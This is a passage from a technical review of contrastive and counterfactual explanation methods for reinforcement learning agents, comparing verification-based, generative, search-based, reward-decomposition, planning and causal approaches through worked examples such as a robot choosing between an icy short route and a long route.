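- The incremental method starts with every feature fixed. It frees the features of the first state one at a time, except those that would let the first action change, and then does the same for the second state and so on. Since all later states are still fixed, each check needs only one copy of the network.
- The reversed method finds contrasts for single steps, then works backwards to find out whether each is independent, dependent or spurious. It then looks for the smallest set that includes a feature from every real contrast.

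They tested these on two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, an agent moves around a grid and sees eight features: its own coordinates, the target's coordinates, and four obstacle sensors. TurtleBot is a robot with nine features, seven of which are distance readings in different directions. When it turns by 30 degrees, six of the readings shift by one place, so most of one state carries over to the next. They recorded 100 runs of each task and counted each run up to each step as a separate execution, which gave 931 executions for GridWorld and 647 for TurtleBot. The time limit was three hours per step.

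| Aim | Method | GridWorld: features, solved, time | TurtleBot: features, solved, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Single query | 33, 98%, 304 s | 6, 91.2%, 1,084 s |
| Minimal | Step by step | 34, 99.9%, 1 s | 24, 100%, 1 s |
| Minimal | Incremental | 18, 99.7%, 1 s | 6, 97.1%, 764 s |
| Smallest | Single query | 14, 29.8%, 405 s | 6, 27.1%, 2,228 s |
| Smallest | Step by step | 35, 98.3%, 4 s | 17, 100%, 77 s |
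| Smallest | Incremental | 7, 17.9%, 1,396 s | 6, 28.8%, 637 s |
| Smallest | Reversed | 7, 99.7%, 39 s | 5, 96.8%, 267 s |

The sizes and times are averages over the solved executions only. Each GridWorld step had eight features and an average execution had between 40 and 50, so a step-by-step explanation with 34 features left out few of them.

The rules alone may not explain the difference between 34 and 18 features, because the single-query method also takes the rules into account and guarantees a minimal explanation, but still needed 33. Perhaps it removed features in an unlucky order. The TurtleBot results are clearer, since both methods that used the rules needed 6 features and the step-by-step method needed 24.

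The comparison between 35 and 7 in GridWorld is fair if the 7 comes from the reversed method, because both averages then cover nearly all the executions. The incremental method's 7 covers fewer than a fifth of them, presumably the shorter ones. The single-query method's average of 14 is puzzling, because two methods that find the smallest explanation must agree on its size. If the 30% of executions that the single-query method solved had an average of 14, the rest would need an average of about 4 for the overall average to be 7, but no explanation had fewer than 5 features, and rounding alone cannot explain the gap.

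The smallest explanations can be very short. In one eight-step GridWorld run, five of the 64 features were enough to force the whole path. These five were part of the agent's location information at the first step and one sensor at the sixth.

Bassan and colleagues also had LIME and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, select as many features as the reversed method had used. For single GridWorld steps, LIME's selection was sufficient 15% of the time and SHAP's 2%. For four or more steps, neither method found a sufficient set in GridWorld, and each did so in at most about 2% of TurtleBot cases. This is a harsh test, because the two methods only score features rather than search for sufficient sets, and they were allowed no extra features. Both also scored low on single steps, so sequences are only part of the problem.

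The verifier's guarantees depend on the written rules. If these allow more than the real task does, the method could still accept impossible contrasts. The networks were also tiny, with two layers of 8 neurons for GridWorld and two layers of 32 for TurtleBot.

### Generating a state for the foil

Someone can write out the rules of a small grid, but hardly those of a video game whose states are images. For such games, researchers have trained networks to generate a changed image directly. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, define a counterfactual state as a minimally changed version of the current state in which the agent's policy chooses a different action. In one example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, and the changed image shows that it would have moved right if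 a certain enemy had been missing. The method has four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the image into 16 numbers. Training removes any information from these numbers that would help to predict the agent's action.
2. A generator learns to rebuild the image from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to get everything related to the action from the probabilities.
3. To explain a choice, the method takes a compressed version of the agent's internal representation and changes it as little as possible until the foil becomes likely. This gives new action probabilities.
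4. The generator combines the new probabilities with the original 16 numbers to produce the changed image.

The method does not consider how the game could have arrived at the new image, and Olson and colleagues say they do not try to explain the long-term effects of a policy. Most of the new images look fairly convincing. On a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real), 30 people rated the new images 4.00 on average, against 4.97 for real images. But one image from Seaquest, in which the player controls a submarine, contains two submarines, although the training data never showed more than one.

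Using real images does not solve the problem. Olson and colleagues also searched 25 million recorded frames for one where the agent had acted differently and its internal representation was closest to the current one. Sometimes the best match had many more or fewer enemies, or came from after a restart of the game. These states were possible, but they differed from the current one in so many ways that they hardly explained anything.

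Unrealistic images can also be informative. One Space Invaders agent could not see its own ship, and the ship never moved in the images generated for it, which helped people notice the flaw. It may not matter much whether a state could occur when the goal is to find out what a network responds to.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler method. It sorts the agent's states into groups by the action the agent chooses, then trains a generator to translate an image from one group to another, much as other systems turn pictures of horses into zebras. A second network judges whether the result looks real and which action it belongs to. Training also requires that translating an image to another group and back restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. In an example from Pacman, the agent does not take the fastest path to a pill. The generated image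 shows that it would have taken that path if a ghost had not been there, so the agent was avoiding the ghost rather than overlooking the path.

Huber and colleagues made their training set by running the agent. They had it act randomly 20% of the time to reach more varied states, then removed duplicates and balanced the number of states for each action. A generator trained this way learns what individual states look like, but not which states can follow one another.

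### Similar states that are many moves apart

Gajcin and Dusparic criticise both methods for treating similarity as a substitute for reachability. They illustrate the problem with a chess position and the question of when a certain rook move would be best. A method designed for classifiers answers with a position that looks much like the original but that no sequence of legal moves could produce from it. They argue that several requirements for a good changed input need new definitions when the input is a state:

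- Closeness should take into account how many moves separate two states as well as how many features differ. A state that looks quite different may be only one move away.
- Actionability usually means leaving alone the features that a developer has marked as unchangeable, such as a person's country of origin. For an agent, the task itself makes some features unchangeable. If the goal can't move, it is no use suggesting a state in which it has moved.
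- Realism usually means similarity to the training data. The states an agent has visited are only a partial substitute, because an agent pursuing one goal may never visit the states that would show how it behaves when pursuing another.

Sequences also make it easier to account for how input features affect one another. A classifier's developers rarely have a full account of these effects, but a task's transitions already contain this information. If a method changes the state only by taking actions in the task, picking up a key also removes it from the floor. Counting the moves between two states can require a lot of computation, though, because finding the shortest path may mean searching a huge number of transitions.

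A state can be reachable from the present one, or only from the start or some earlier point. A pawn in chess never moves backwards, so once it has moved, a position with that pawn on its original square is unreachable, though it could have occurred at this point in a different game. Someone who wants to know what to do next needs states that are reachable from the present one, while an explanation of why the agent just chose A rather than B needs an alternative to the present state that was reachable from the start or some earlier point. Gajcin and Dusparic similarly distinguish prefactual explanations, which concern the future, from counterfactual ones, which concern a different past.

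### Searching along real transitions

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, put the new idea of closeness into practice. Their method starts from the current state *x* and searches a tree of possible actions for a sequence *A* that leads to a state where the agent chooses the foil *a*′. It looks for the sequence with the lowest value of

*L*(*x*, *A*, *a*′) = α*R*(*x*, *A*) + β*F*(*x*, *A*) + γ*S*(*x*, *A*, *a*′).

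Here *R* is the number of actions, scaled between 0 and 1. *F* is one minus the probability that the agent would take these actions. It is meant to prevent misleading answers, such as saying that an agent would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key, when it always prefers the blue one. *S* is the probability that the agent would not choose the foil at the end, which matters in tasks with an element of chance. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each term.

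They compared RACCER with the method of Huber and colleagues on two small tasks. In one, the agent has to line up with a dragon and shoot it while trees and walls grow back in the way. In the other, it has to cross a frozen lake.

| Measure | Dragon: Huber | Dragon: RACCER | Lake: Huber | Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a state | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| State is realistic | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
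| Agent chooses the foil there | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Similarity of features (1 is identical) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Distance in actions (1 is worst) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

The states generated for the dragon task looked almost the same as the original (a similarity of 0.98), but almost all were out of reach (a distance of 0.98). A state got the worst distance score of 1 if a search of up to 20 actions did not find it, so some may have been reachable by a longer route. All the states generated for the lake task were realistic in that they contained an agent and a goal, but none seems to have been within reach.

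RACCER scored 100% on both measures, but it could hardly have scored lower, because it only considers states that the task can produce and discards any in which the agent doesn't choose the foil. The comparison also used small grids, whereas Huber and colleagues designed their method for images.

The drawback of RACCER's approach is that it sometimes finds no answer. This happened in 123 of the 500 dragon cases, but in 80 of them a well-trained agent would never choose the foil. For example, if the dragon is in the rightmost column, the agent never has a reason to move left. Finding no answer is arguably correct in these cases, although the foil is infeasible because of the agent's policy, not the rules. RACCER missed a possible answer in the other 43 cases, and in only 5 of the 400 lake cases.

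A more basic problem is that RACCER looks forward from the present state and favours actions the agent is likely to take. If someone asks why the agent moved up rather than shooting, the answer may well be a state the agent is about to reach anyway, in which it does shoot. This answer helps predict what the agent will do, but it describes a later stage of the same run, not an alternative to the present state.

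*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes two variants of RACCER. RACCER-Rewind returns to a state several steps earlier and looks for different actions that would have led to a different decision. RACCER-Advance looks forward, like the original, but replaces the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects sequences of actions. The paper tests both variants, the original RACCER and an adapted version of Huber and colleagues' method on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme, in which the agent moves bikes between five stations. The state has 38 features, including the weather and the number of bikes at each station.

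| Method | Plausible states | Share of features changed | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | 82% | 0.69 | under 0.001 s, after about 16 hours of training |
| RACCER | 100% | 0.31 | 191 s |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 0.57 | 35 s |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 0.59 | 71 s |

All four methods found an answer for 99% of the 100 states tested, partly because the researchers did not name a foil and accepted any change of action, and the agent had many actions to choose from. The plausibility test was also weak, because it only checked that the bikes, loans and shortages at each station stayed within the station's capacity. A state with more bikes than the whole scheme owns could still have passed. The 82% figure may therefore make the generated states look more plausible than they were.

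When work on agents follows real transitions, it usually changes the agent's actions instead of looking for a changed state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that compare an agent's run with one where some actions differ, and *ACTER* (2024) uses sequences of changed actions to diagnose failures such as car crashes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that there is still much less research on counterfactuals for agents than for classifiers.

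Following real transitions also makes it harder to isolate a difference. RACCER-Rewind's states differ from the original in 59% of their features, or about 22 of the 38, because time passes and people keep borrowing and returning bikes while the agent acts differently. Most of these changes probably have nothing to do with the agent's decision. One could reset them one at a time to see which matter, but this would again create states that the task might never produce. The minimal contrasts of Bassan and colleagues avoid the problem because they contain only features that have to change for the agent to act differently under the rules. So far, this works only for networks small enough to verify.

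## What would have followed the other action

Comparing the consequences of two actions requires no made-up state, because both futures start from the state the agent was actually in. But the question "why not the other action?" doesn't specify what the agent would have done after that action. For the car choosing between roads A and B, the answer depended on whether it would take the shortcut.

### Three readings of "why not the short route?"

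In world A, with the marker on, the robot at the junction takes the long route, which is worth 14. The earlier value of 8 for the short route was based on the robot finishing whichever route it started. Suppose instead that it can turn round, and someone asks why it didn't step onto the short route.

The robot loses 1 point for that step. From there, carrying on over the ice is worth −1 − 10 + 20 = 9, while going back and taking the long route is worth −1 + 14 = 13. A robot that acts optimally after the foil therefore turns back, and the foil is worth −1 + 13 = 12. The answer is then that the foil would have wasted two moves. This answer leaves out the ice, which is the only reason to avoid the short route.

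The questioner may have had a different foil in mind:

- An action foil replaces one action, after which the agent follows its usual policy.
- A plan foil fixes some or all of the actions that follow as well.
- A policy foil replaces the rule by which the agent chooses, in every state where the new rule differs.

In this table's policy foil, the robot ignores the marker, which is on half the time, and always takes the short route to the end.

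| Foil | What the robot would do | Value of fact | Value of foil | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | step onto the short route, turn back, take the long route | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Plan | take the short route to the end | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Policy | take the short route every time | 16 on average | 13 on average | 3 |

In world B, the action foil again leads the robot to turn back, and the gap is again 2 (24 against 22). The action foil therefore gives the same answer in both worlds, even though it takes the consequences into account.

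The action foil is still the right choice for an operator who wants to know how much harm a single wrong turn would do. It would show that the robot can easily correct the mistake. But action values assume an action foil, so methods based on them answer this question regardless of what the user asked. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected 168 questions that people asked about plans. Only 35 asked why the plan used one action rather than another in a particular state. The most common kind, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included an action at all, which leaves the rest of the plan free to change.

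### Splitting the difference by kind of reward

The plan foil gives a gap of 6 in both worlds, but the 6 points have different sources. Subtracting the short route's rewards from the long route's gives:

| Kind of reward | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | −4 | −4 |
| Avoided slips | +10 | 0 |
| Parcel | 0 | +10 |
| Reaching the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +6 | +6 |

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, produce such tables for trained agents. The agent learns a separate action value *Q*_c for each kind of reward *c*, and these add up to the usual action value. The explanation for choosing *a*₁ over *a*₂ is the list of differences

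Δ_c = *Q*_c(*s*, *a*₁) − *Q*_c(*s*, *a*₂).

With a dozen kinds of reward the list becomes hard to read, so they shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation:

1. Add up everything that counts against the chosen action.
2. Take the advantages, from the largest down, until their sum exceeds that total.
3. Add up the selected advantages again without the smallest one. Then take the disadvantages, from the largest down, until their sum exceeds this new figure.

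The third step shows why the explanation needs every advantage it lists. Suppose the differences are +6, +5, +1, −7 and −0.5. The disadvantages total 7.5, so the explanation needs both the +6 and the +5. Without the +5, the −7 alone would outweigh the +6, so the explanation consists of +6, +5 and −7.

These are still differences between action values, so they assume an action foil. If the robot can turn round, the foil takes 8 moves and the long route takes 6. The split is then +2 for moves and 0 for slips, and a user would read that the robot took the long route to save moves. Making the whole route a single choice might fix this. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* mentions a 2023 method by Rietz and colleagues that combines reward decomposition with a hierarchical policy, in which each high-level choice starts a lower-level policy for a subtask. If "take the short route" were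 such a choice, its value would include the risk of slipping on the ice.

The separate values must also assume the same future. An earlier algorithm called HRA updates each one towards

*r*_c + γ max over *a*′ of *Q*_c(*s*′, *a*′),

which supposes that the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that one kind of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update towards

*r*_c + γ*Q*_c(*s*′, *a*⁺), where *a*⁺ = arg max over *a*′ of Σ_c *Q*_c(*s*′, *a*′),

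so every component follows the action that is best overall. They prove that, when the values are stored in a table, each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy.

In a small grid task, the HRA agent stood one square below a treasure worth 15 points and walked into a wall repeatedly until the run ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the run at once. The agent's values for every other action included both the treasure and some gold elsewhere, because the gold component was calculated as if the agent would later go to the gold, and the treasure component as if it would later go to the treasure. Inspecting the components helped the researchers find this fault, but as an explanation, the components describe a future that the agent's policy never produces.

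The method needs a reward that divides into meaningful parts, and an agent trained on those parts. Even then, the parts may not be the reasons a user expects. In a simulated moon landing, an agent close to the landing pad chose its actions mainly because of rewards for low speed and for being near the pad, while the penalty for crashing had hardly any influence. This is useful for a developer to know, because the designers had added these shaping rewards to guide training and don't ultimately want to maximise them.

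### Recording which states the agent expects

An entry of +10 for avoided slips, like a total action value, does not show whether the other action would have led to rare accidents or a regular penalty. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove that one cannot generally work out the expected future states from action values alone. In their example, an agent moves up or down and can then earn 2 points on either path. Both first actions have a value of 2, so the value does not show which path the agent expects to follow. The proof applies to tasks with more than one optimal policy. Someone who also has the agent's policy and an accurate model of the task can still simulate what comes next.

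Yau and colleagues therefore record the expected states during training. For each state and action they keep a belief map *H*(*s*, *a*), which lists how many times the agent can expect to meet each later state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates an action value, it also updates the map:

*H*(*s*, *a*) ← *H*(*s*, *a*) + α(1₍s,a₎ + γ*H*(*s*′, *a*⁺) − *H*(*s*, *a*)).

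Here α is the learning rate, *a*⁺ is the action with the highest value in the next state, and 1₍s,a₎ adds one visit to the current pair. The update for *Q* is the same, with the reward in place of the visit. So if *Q* and the expected visits both start at zero, multiplying each pair's expected visits by its reward and summing gives exactly *Q*(*s*, *a*) after every update.

For the whole short route in world A, treating a slip as a state of its own, the map contains 2 moves, 0.2 slips and 1 arrival at the goal:

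2 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−50) + 1 × 20 = 8.

If a toll replaced the ice, the map would contain 1 toll instead of 0.2 slips, so it would show the difference between the two cases.

Subtracting one action's map from another's gives the contrast. In one state of a taxi task, this showed that the best and second-best actions led to different but equally good routes. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

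Nobody can add a belief map to an agent that has finished training. The maps match the action values exactly only when both are stored in tables. Yau and colleagues train neural networks to estimate the maps for larger tasks, but the networks start from random values, so the proof no longer applies. They acknowledge that the method suits low-dimensional tasks that are easy to visualise.

A belief map adds up visits over time, so it doesn't show when they happen. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) estimates the expected outcome for each future step separately. An outcome can be a reward or an event, such as reaching the goal. If *E*₀(*s*, *a*) is the expected outcome of the action itself, the outcome *k* steps later is

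*E*ₖ(*s*, *a*) = E[*E*ₖ₋₁(*s*′, π(*s*′))],

the average over possible next states of what the policy would bring about *k* − 1 steps after that. For the robot that can turn round, this would show arrival at step 6 after the fact and at step 8 after the foil. The delay is now visible, but π takes over after the first action, so the slip is still missing. It would take a plan foil to show a 20% chance of slipping at step 2. The estimates can also have large worst-case errors for actions the agent would not choose, and a foil is always such an action.

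### Comparing chains of causes

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, connect each action to the reward through a chain of causes, without predicting the whole future. They illustrate this with a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II:

1. A person draws a graph of which variables affect which others, and labels each arrow with the action that activates it. For example, the number of supply depots affects the size of the army when the agent trains units, and the size of the army affects how many enemy units it destroys when it attacks.
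2. During training, the system learns equations for the size of these effects.
3. To explain an action, it follows the arrows from the action to the rewards and reports only the first and last links.
4. To answer "why not that action?", it traces a second chain for the foil, under hypothetical conditions that would favour the foil, and looks for variables whose values differ.

In their example, the agent builds a supply depot and the user asks why it doesn't build barracks. The answer is that more supply depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. This answer is based on comparing the agent's one depot with the three in the hypothetical case.

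But the graph also connects barracks to the army, and the army to the same two goals. Under Lipton's difference condition, the goals cannot explain why the agent chose depots over barracks, because they belong to both chains. Only the shortage of depots can explain that choice. The answer also omits what would have happened if the agent had built barracks with only one depot, which is arguably what the user wanted to know.

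Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agents' next actions in six tasks. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 95%, depending on the task and the type of equation. This is indirect evidence at best, because equations that predict the chosen action well may still be wrong about the consequences of the others. The graph can also be wrong. If the person who draws it for world A leaves out the ice, slipping will not appear in the explanation, however much the equations are trained.

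### Asking a planner for a plan that contains the foil

A planning program starts from an explicit model of what each action requires and does, so it can work out a new plan around the foil. Krarup and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. The user asks a contrastive question about a plan.
2. The system turns the foil into a constraint, for example that the plan must contain a certain action.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning model.
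4. The planner solves the new model, and the user compares the two plans.

In one example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. The original plan has Jerry carry both and takes about 20.0 time units. When the user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, the planner finds a plan in which Tom does, and it takes 23.5.

Asking why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4 leads to the same problem as in the example of the robot that turns back. In the new plan, Tom sets up the shelf, never uses it, and continues with the original plan, for a total of 23.0. The foil is in the plan but serves no purpose. Krarup and colleagues therefore offer a stricter constraint that requires a chain of effects from the requested action to one of the goals. The resulting plan takes 29.0. Tom now has to set up shelf 4 because he puts a pallet down on it and then picks it up again, but setting up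 the shelf is no more sensible than before.

The stricter constraint would not stop the robot in world A from turning back. The robot must step onto the short route before it can return from it to the junction, so a chain of effects leads from that step to the goal. A better solution is to let the user ask again, as Krarup and colleagues intend. A user who sees the robot turn back can add a second constraint that forbids turning back.

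The answer is reliable only if the planner finds the best plan under each set of constraints. Adding a constraint can never improve the best possible plan, so if the plan with the foil is better than the original, the original was not the best. A worse plan with the foil may only mean that the planner missed a better one, which would make the foil look worse than it is.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) ask the user for a complete alternative plan, so the system has no gaps to fill. The original plan may then be preferable either because the alternative fails or because it has a higher cost. They illustrate both reasons with a version of the game Montezuma's Revenge in which the agent jumps over a skull to reach a key, at a cost of 20.

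If the user suggests walking left through the skull, the plan fails. To explain why, the system lists the concepts that are false in that state, such as "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" or "holding the key". It then tries moving left in random simulator states. When the move works without the key, the system removes "holding the key" from the list, and continues until only the likely requirement remains. If no concept remains, the user's vocabulary lacks the one that matters, and the system can ask the user for more concepts.

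If the user suggests attacking the skull, the plan works but costs more. The system looks for the fewest concepts needed to show this, and reports that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. This figure is the lowest cost among randomly sampled states with a skull on the left, so the statement is false if the sample missed a state with a lower cost. The method also requires classifiers that recognise the user's concepts and a simulator in which the result of each action is certain, so it could not represent a 20% chance of slipping.

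The reasons can also be rules that the alternative would break. The system in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* draws up hospital schedules under 20 rules about staffing and nurses' preferences. To answer a question about a nurse's shift, it checks which penalties would follow in schedules with a different assignment. Leaving a night shift with one nurse instead of three adds a 7-point penalty, while splitting a nurse's days off adds 3 points. As with reward decomposition, the user can see which consideration decided the assignment, but the designers chose the penalty values.

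### Turning the question into a policy

An agent trained by reward may have no planning model to constrain. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, instead change the agent's preferences near the present state and simulate the result. Their example question is why an agent moves up and then right instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then up. The method works as follows:

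1. Give the actions in the user's question a bonus, *Q*_I, and add it to the agent's learned action values, *Q*_t. This gives *Q*_f = *Q*_t + *Q*_I, and the foil policy chooses actions by *Q*_f.
2. Make the bonus fade with the distance *d* from the present state, by multiplying it by exp(−(*d*/σ)²). Further away, the agent returns to its usual behaviour.
3. Simulate the usual policy and the foil policy from the present state. This requires a model of the task's transitions, which the system learns if it does not have one.
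4. Use classifiers to translate both runs into terms such as "next to a trap" or "at the goal", and report the consequences that occur only under the usual policy, or those that differ in either direction.

The formula for the bonus seems to contain a mistake. It bases the bonus on the foil's immediate reward minus that of the usual action. This difference is zero at the robot's junction, where both moves have a reward of -1. If the foil has the lower immediate reward, the difference is negative and the bonus becomes a penalty. To make the agent choose the foil, as the researchers intend, the bonus has to exceed the gap between the action values.

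Suppose that it is 10% larger than this gap, and that only the bonus for the current move counts. At the junction, the gap between the long route and a step onto the short one is 2. A bonus of 2.2 is therefore enough to make the robot take that step. On the next square, the gap between turning back and going on is 13 − 9 = 4, so the bonus is 4.4 before fading. What happens next depends on σ:

| σ | Weight one square away | Bonus for going on | Result |
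|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 | 4.1 | the robot crosses the ice |
| 2 | 0.78 | 3.4 | the robot turns back |

In the second case, the robot regains the full bonus at the junction and steps onto the short route again, so it walks back and forth until the simulation ends. Whether the answer to "why not the short route?" mentions ice therefore depends on σ, which the question does not specify.

The way the robot's moves are simulated can also hide the danger of the ice, even when the robot crosses it. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest simulating the most likely transition at each step. The robot has an 80% chance of not slipping, so the simulated robot reaches the goal in two moves without harm, and the short route looks better than the one the robot chose. They also mention building a Markov chain, which would include the less likely outcomes and their probabilities but takes more computation.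 They have not yet tested the method on complex tasks, where simulating even two policies may take a lot of computation.

A more direct approach is to write the foil policy as a program. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use language models to do this from questions in ordinary language. Their test case is an agent that controls two pumps in order to keep the water in two tanks at set levels. The system supports three kinds of foil:

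- For an action foil, it holds a chosen action for a period, such as 2.5 volts on the first pump.
- For a behaviour foil, it changes the style of the actions in response to words like "conservative" or "aggressive".
- For a policy foil, one language model writes a new controller, such as one that only switches between two voltages. A second model checks whether it matches the request, and a third helps to correct errors.

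"Conservative" becomes the formula *a*ₜ(new) = *a*ₜ₋₁(new) + α(*a*ₜ(old) − *a*ₜ₋₁(new)), with α between 0 and 1. If the agent would have raised the voltage from 2 to 6 and kept it there, an α of 0.3 gives 3.2 at the first step and 4.04 at the second. The formula makes a vague foil precise, but the chosen α may not match what the user meant by "conservative".

One question was about a moment when the water level in the first tank initially moved away from its new target. Kim and colleagues simulated the opposite pump movements, which reduced this problem in the first tank but worsened it in the second, and made control worse overall. The explanation therefore includes a consequence that someone watching only the first tank would have missed.

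In the paper's examples, the foil lasts 200 seconds, or ten steps, before the original policy takes over again. Its length matters for the same reason as σ. A one-step foil would let the robot in world A turn back, while a two-step foil would take it across the ice.

GPT-4.1 chose the right kind of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions when its instructions included examples. Writing policies was harder, and the code sometimes did not do what the user had asked. The model that corrects errors reduced both the number of attempts and the number of failures. But a language model also judges whether the code fits the request, so if it and the model that wrote the code misinterpret the request in the same way, the error could go unnoticed. Newer language models should make fewer such errors, but a simulator would still be needed to determine the policy's consequences.

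Users may also have a result in mind rather than a policy. *BXRL* (2026) describes an earlier method, COUNTERPOL, which takes a target for the total reward from the user and finds the smallest change to the policy that would reach it. The new policy serves as the foil, and the method measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies.

### When the model of consequences is wrong

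Without an accurate simulator, most of these comparisons depend on something learned from the agent's experience, which tends to be least reliable for the foil. A well-trained agent rarely takes actions it estimates to be worse, so it collects little data about what follows them. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that their explanations need accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, which requires a lot of exploration during training.

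Suppose the robot in world A crossed the ice only 10 times before it learned to avoid it. There is an 11% chance that it never slipped (0.8¹⁰). A transition model learned from these crossings would contain no slips and would value the short route at 18, or 4 more than the long route. The user would conclude that the robot had made a mistake. If the robot slipped five times instead, the model would value the short route at −7, and the long route's advantage would be 21 instead of 6.

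Small errors also accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it has only a 36% chance of getting 20 steps in a row right. This affects forecasts for both the fact and the foil, but one can check the forecast for the fact against what the agent goes on to do. Errors in the forecast for the foil can last indefinitely, because nobody sees what would have followed the foil unless they try it.

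An explanation can also correctly describe what an agent expects when those expectations are wrong. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. Its belief maps showed too high a chance of going bust after taking another card, which explains why the agent stopped early. An accurate simulation would have shown the true, lower risk, but not why the agent declined the card.

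The same difference would arise if someone gritted the ice in world A after training. A simulation of the present world would favour the short route, but a belief map from training would still contain 0.2 slips on that route, which is why the robot avoids it. A transition model trained separately from the agent may show neither what would happen nor why the agent acted as it did, because it may not match the world and the agent never used it to choose its actions.

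## Tracing an outcome back through many decisions

People also ask why a whole run ended as it did, for example why a robot ran out of power rather than reaching its charger. Here, the fact is the outcome of a trajectory, and the foil is a different outcome. To find what made the difference, one can change some of the agent's actions and work out the run that would have followed, called the counterfactual trajectory.

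No single action need be responsible. Suppose a robot can reach its charger in 8 moves but makes two detours of 2 moves each, and its battery runs out before it arrives. Whether one detour made the difference depends on the battery:

| Detours made | Moves needed | Battery for 10 moves | Battery for 9 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (the actual run) | 12 | fails | fails |
| First only | 10 | succeeds | fails |
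| Second only | 10 | succeeds | fails |
| Neither | 8 | succeeds | succeeds |

With the 10-move battery, leaving out either detour would have saved the run, so calling one of them the cause would be arbitrary. With the 9-move battery, the run would still have failed if just one detour had been left out, although the detours are clearly why it failed.

When correcting any one of several steps would have made a failed run succeed, researchers often pick one by convention. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *HPFA* (2026) both choose the earliest such step. Here that is the first detour, even though the second made just as much difference.

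Shapley values would give each detour half the blame with either battery, even though one change would have been enough with the 10-move battery but not with the 9-move battery. A common measure of responsibility reflects this difference. It scores an action 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the smallest number of other actions that must change before changing this one makes a difference. Each detour scores 1 with the 10-move battery and 1/2 with the 9-move battery.

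### A new future or the same luck

The battery example involves no chance. When a task does, "what would have happened?" can mean two things. After making the change, we can either sample new random events or keep the ones that occurred in the original run.

With the marker on, the short route in world A takes 2 moves, which lose 1 point each. It earns 20 points at the goal and carries a 20% chance of slipping on the ice, which loses 50. Suppose the first square also holds a coin worth 1 point. If the robot picks up the coin at the first step and slips at the second, its total is 20 − 2 + 1 − 50 = −31. Would the run have gone better if the robot had left the coin?

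| What we hold fixed | Total without the coin | Compared with the actual run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: sample new futures | 20 − 2 − 0.2 × 50 = 8 on average | 39 better |
| The robot's luck on the ice | 20 − 2 − 50 = −32 | 1 worse |

If the coin had nothing to do with the slip, the second answer is right for this run. The figure of 39 comes from comparing one unlucky run with the average of many. Averaging on both sides avoids this mistake and gives 9 with the coin and 8 without, but it shows the effect of picking up coins in general rather than in this run.

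The two answers also differ when the action does affect the risk. Say the robot could have put on grips that lower the chance of slipping from 20% to 5%. In a new future with grips, it would slip 5% of the time. To hold its luck fixed, we need to know how chance works on the ice. Suppose a random number between 0 and 1 is drawn for each crossing, and the robot slips if the number is below its chance of slipping. The robot slipped without grips, so its number was below 0.2. A quarter of the numbers below 0.2 are below 0.05, so there is a 25% chance that it would have slipped even with grips.

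### The best run with a few changes

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use this idea to look for the few actions that would have most improved a run. They write each transition as an equation in a structural causal model,

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*S*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *U*ₜ),

where *U*ₜ is noise that stands for luck at step *t*. Once the noise has a value, the state and the action determine the next state. The observed run shows which noise values are possible, and these give the probability of each next state under a different action with the same luck.

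They also have to choose the function *g*. They use the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019):

*S*ₜ₊₁ = arg max over *s* of [ log *P*(*s* | *S*ₜ, *A*ₜ) + *U*ₜ(*s*) ].

The model draws a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution for each possible next state *s* and adds it to the logarithm of that state's probability *P*. The state with the highest sum occurs. The shape of the Gumbel distribution ensures that each state occurs with its probability *P*. With only two possible next states, this works like using a single random number, as in the example with the grips.

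The model has a property called counterfactual stability. Let *P* be the probabilities under the actual state and action, and *P*′ those under the alternative. If

*P*′(observed outcome) / *P*(observed outcome) ≥ *P*′(other outcome) / *P*(other outcome),

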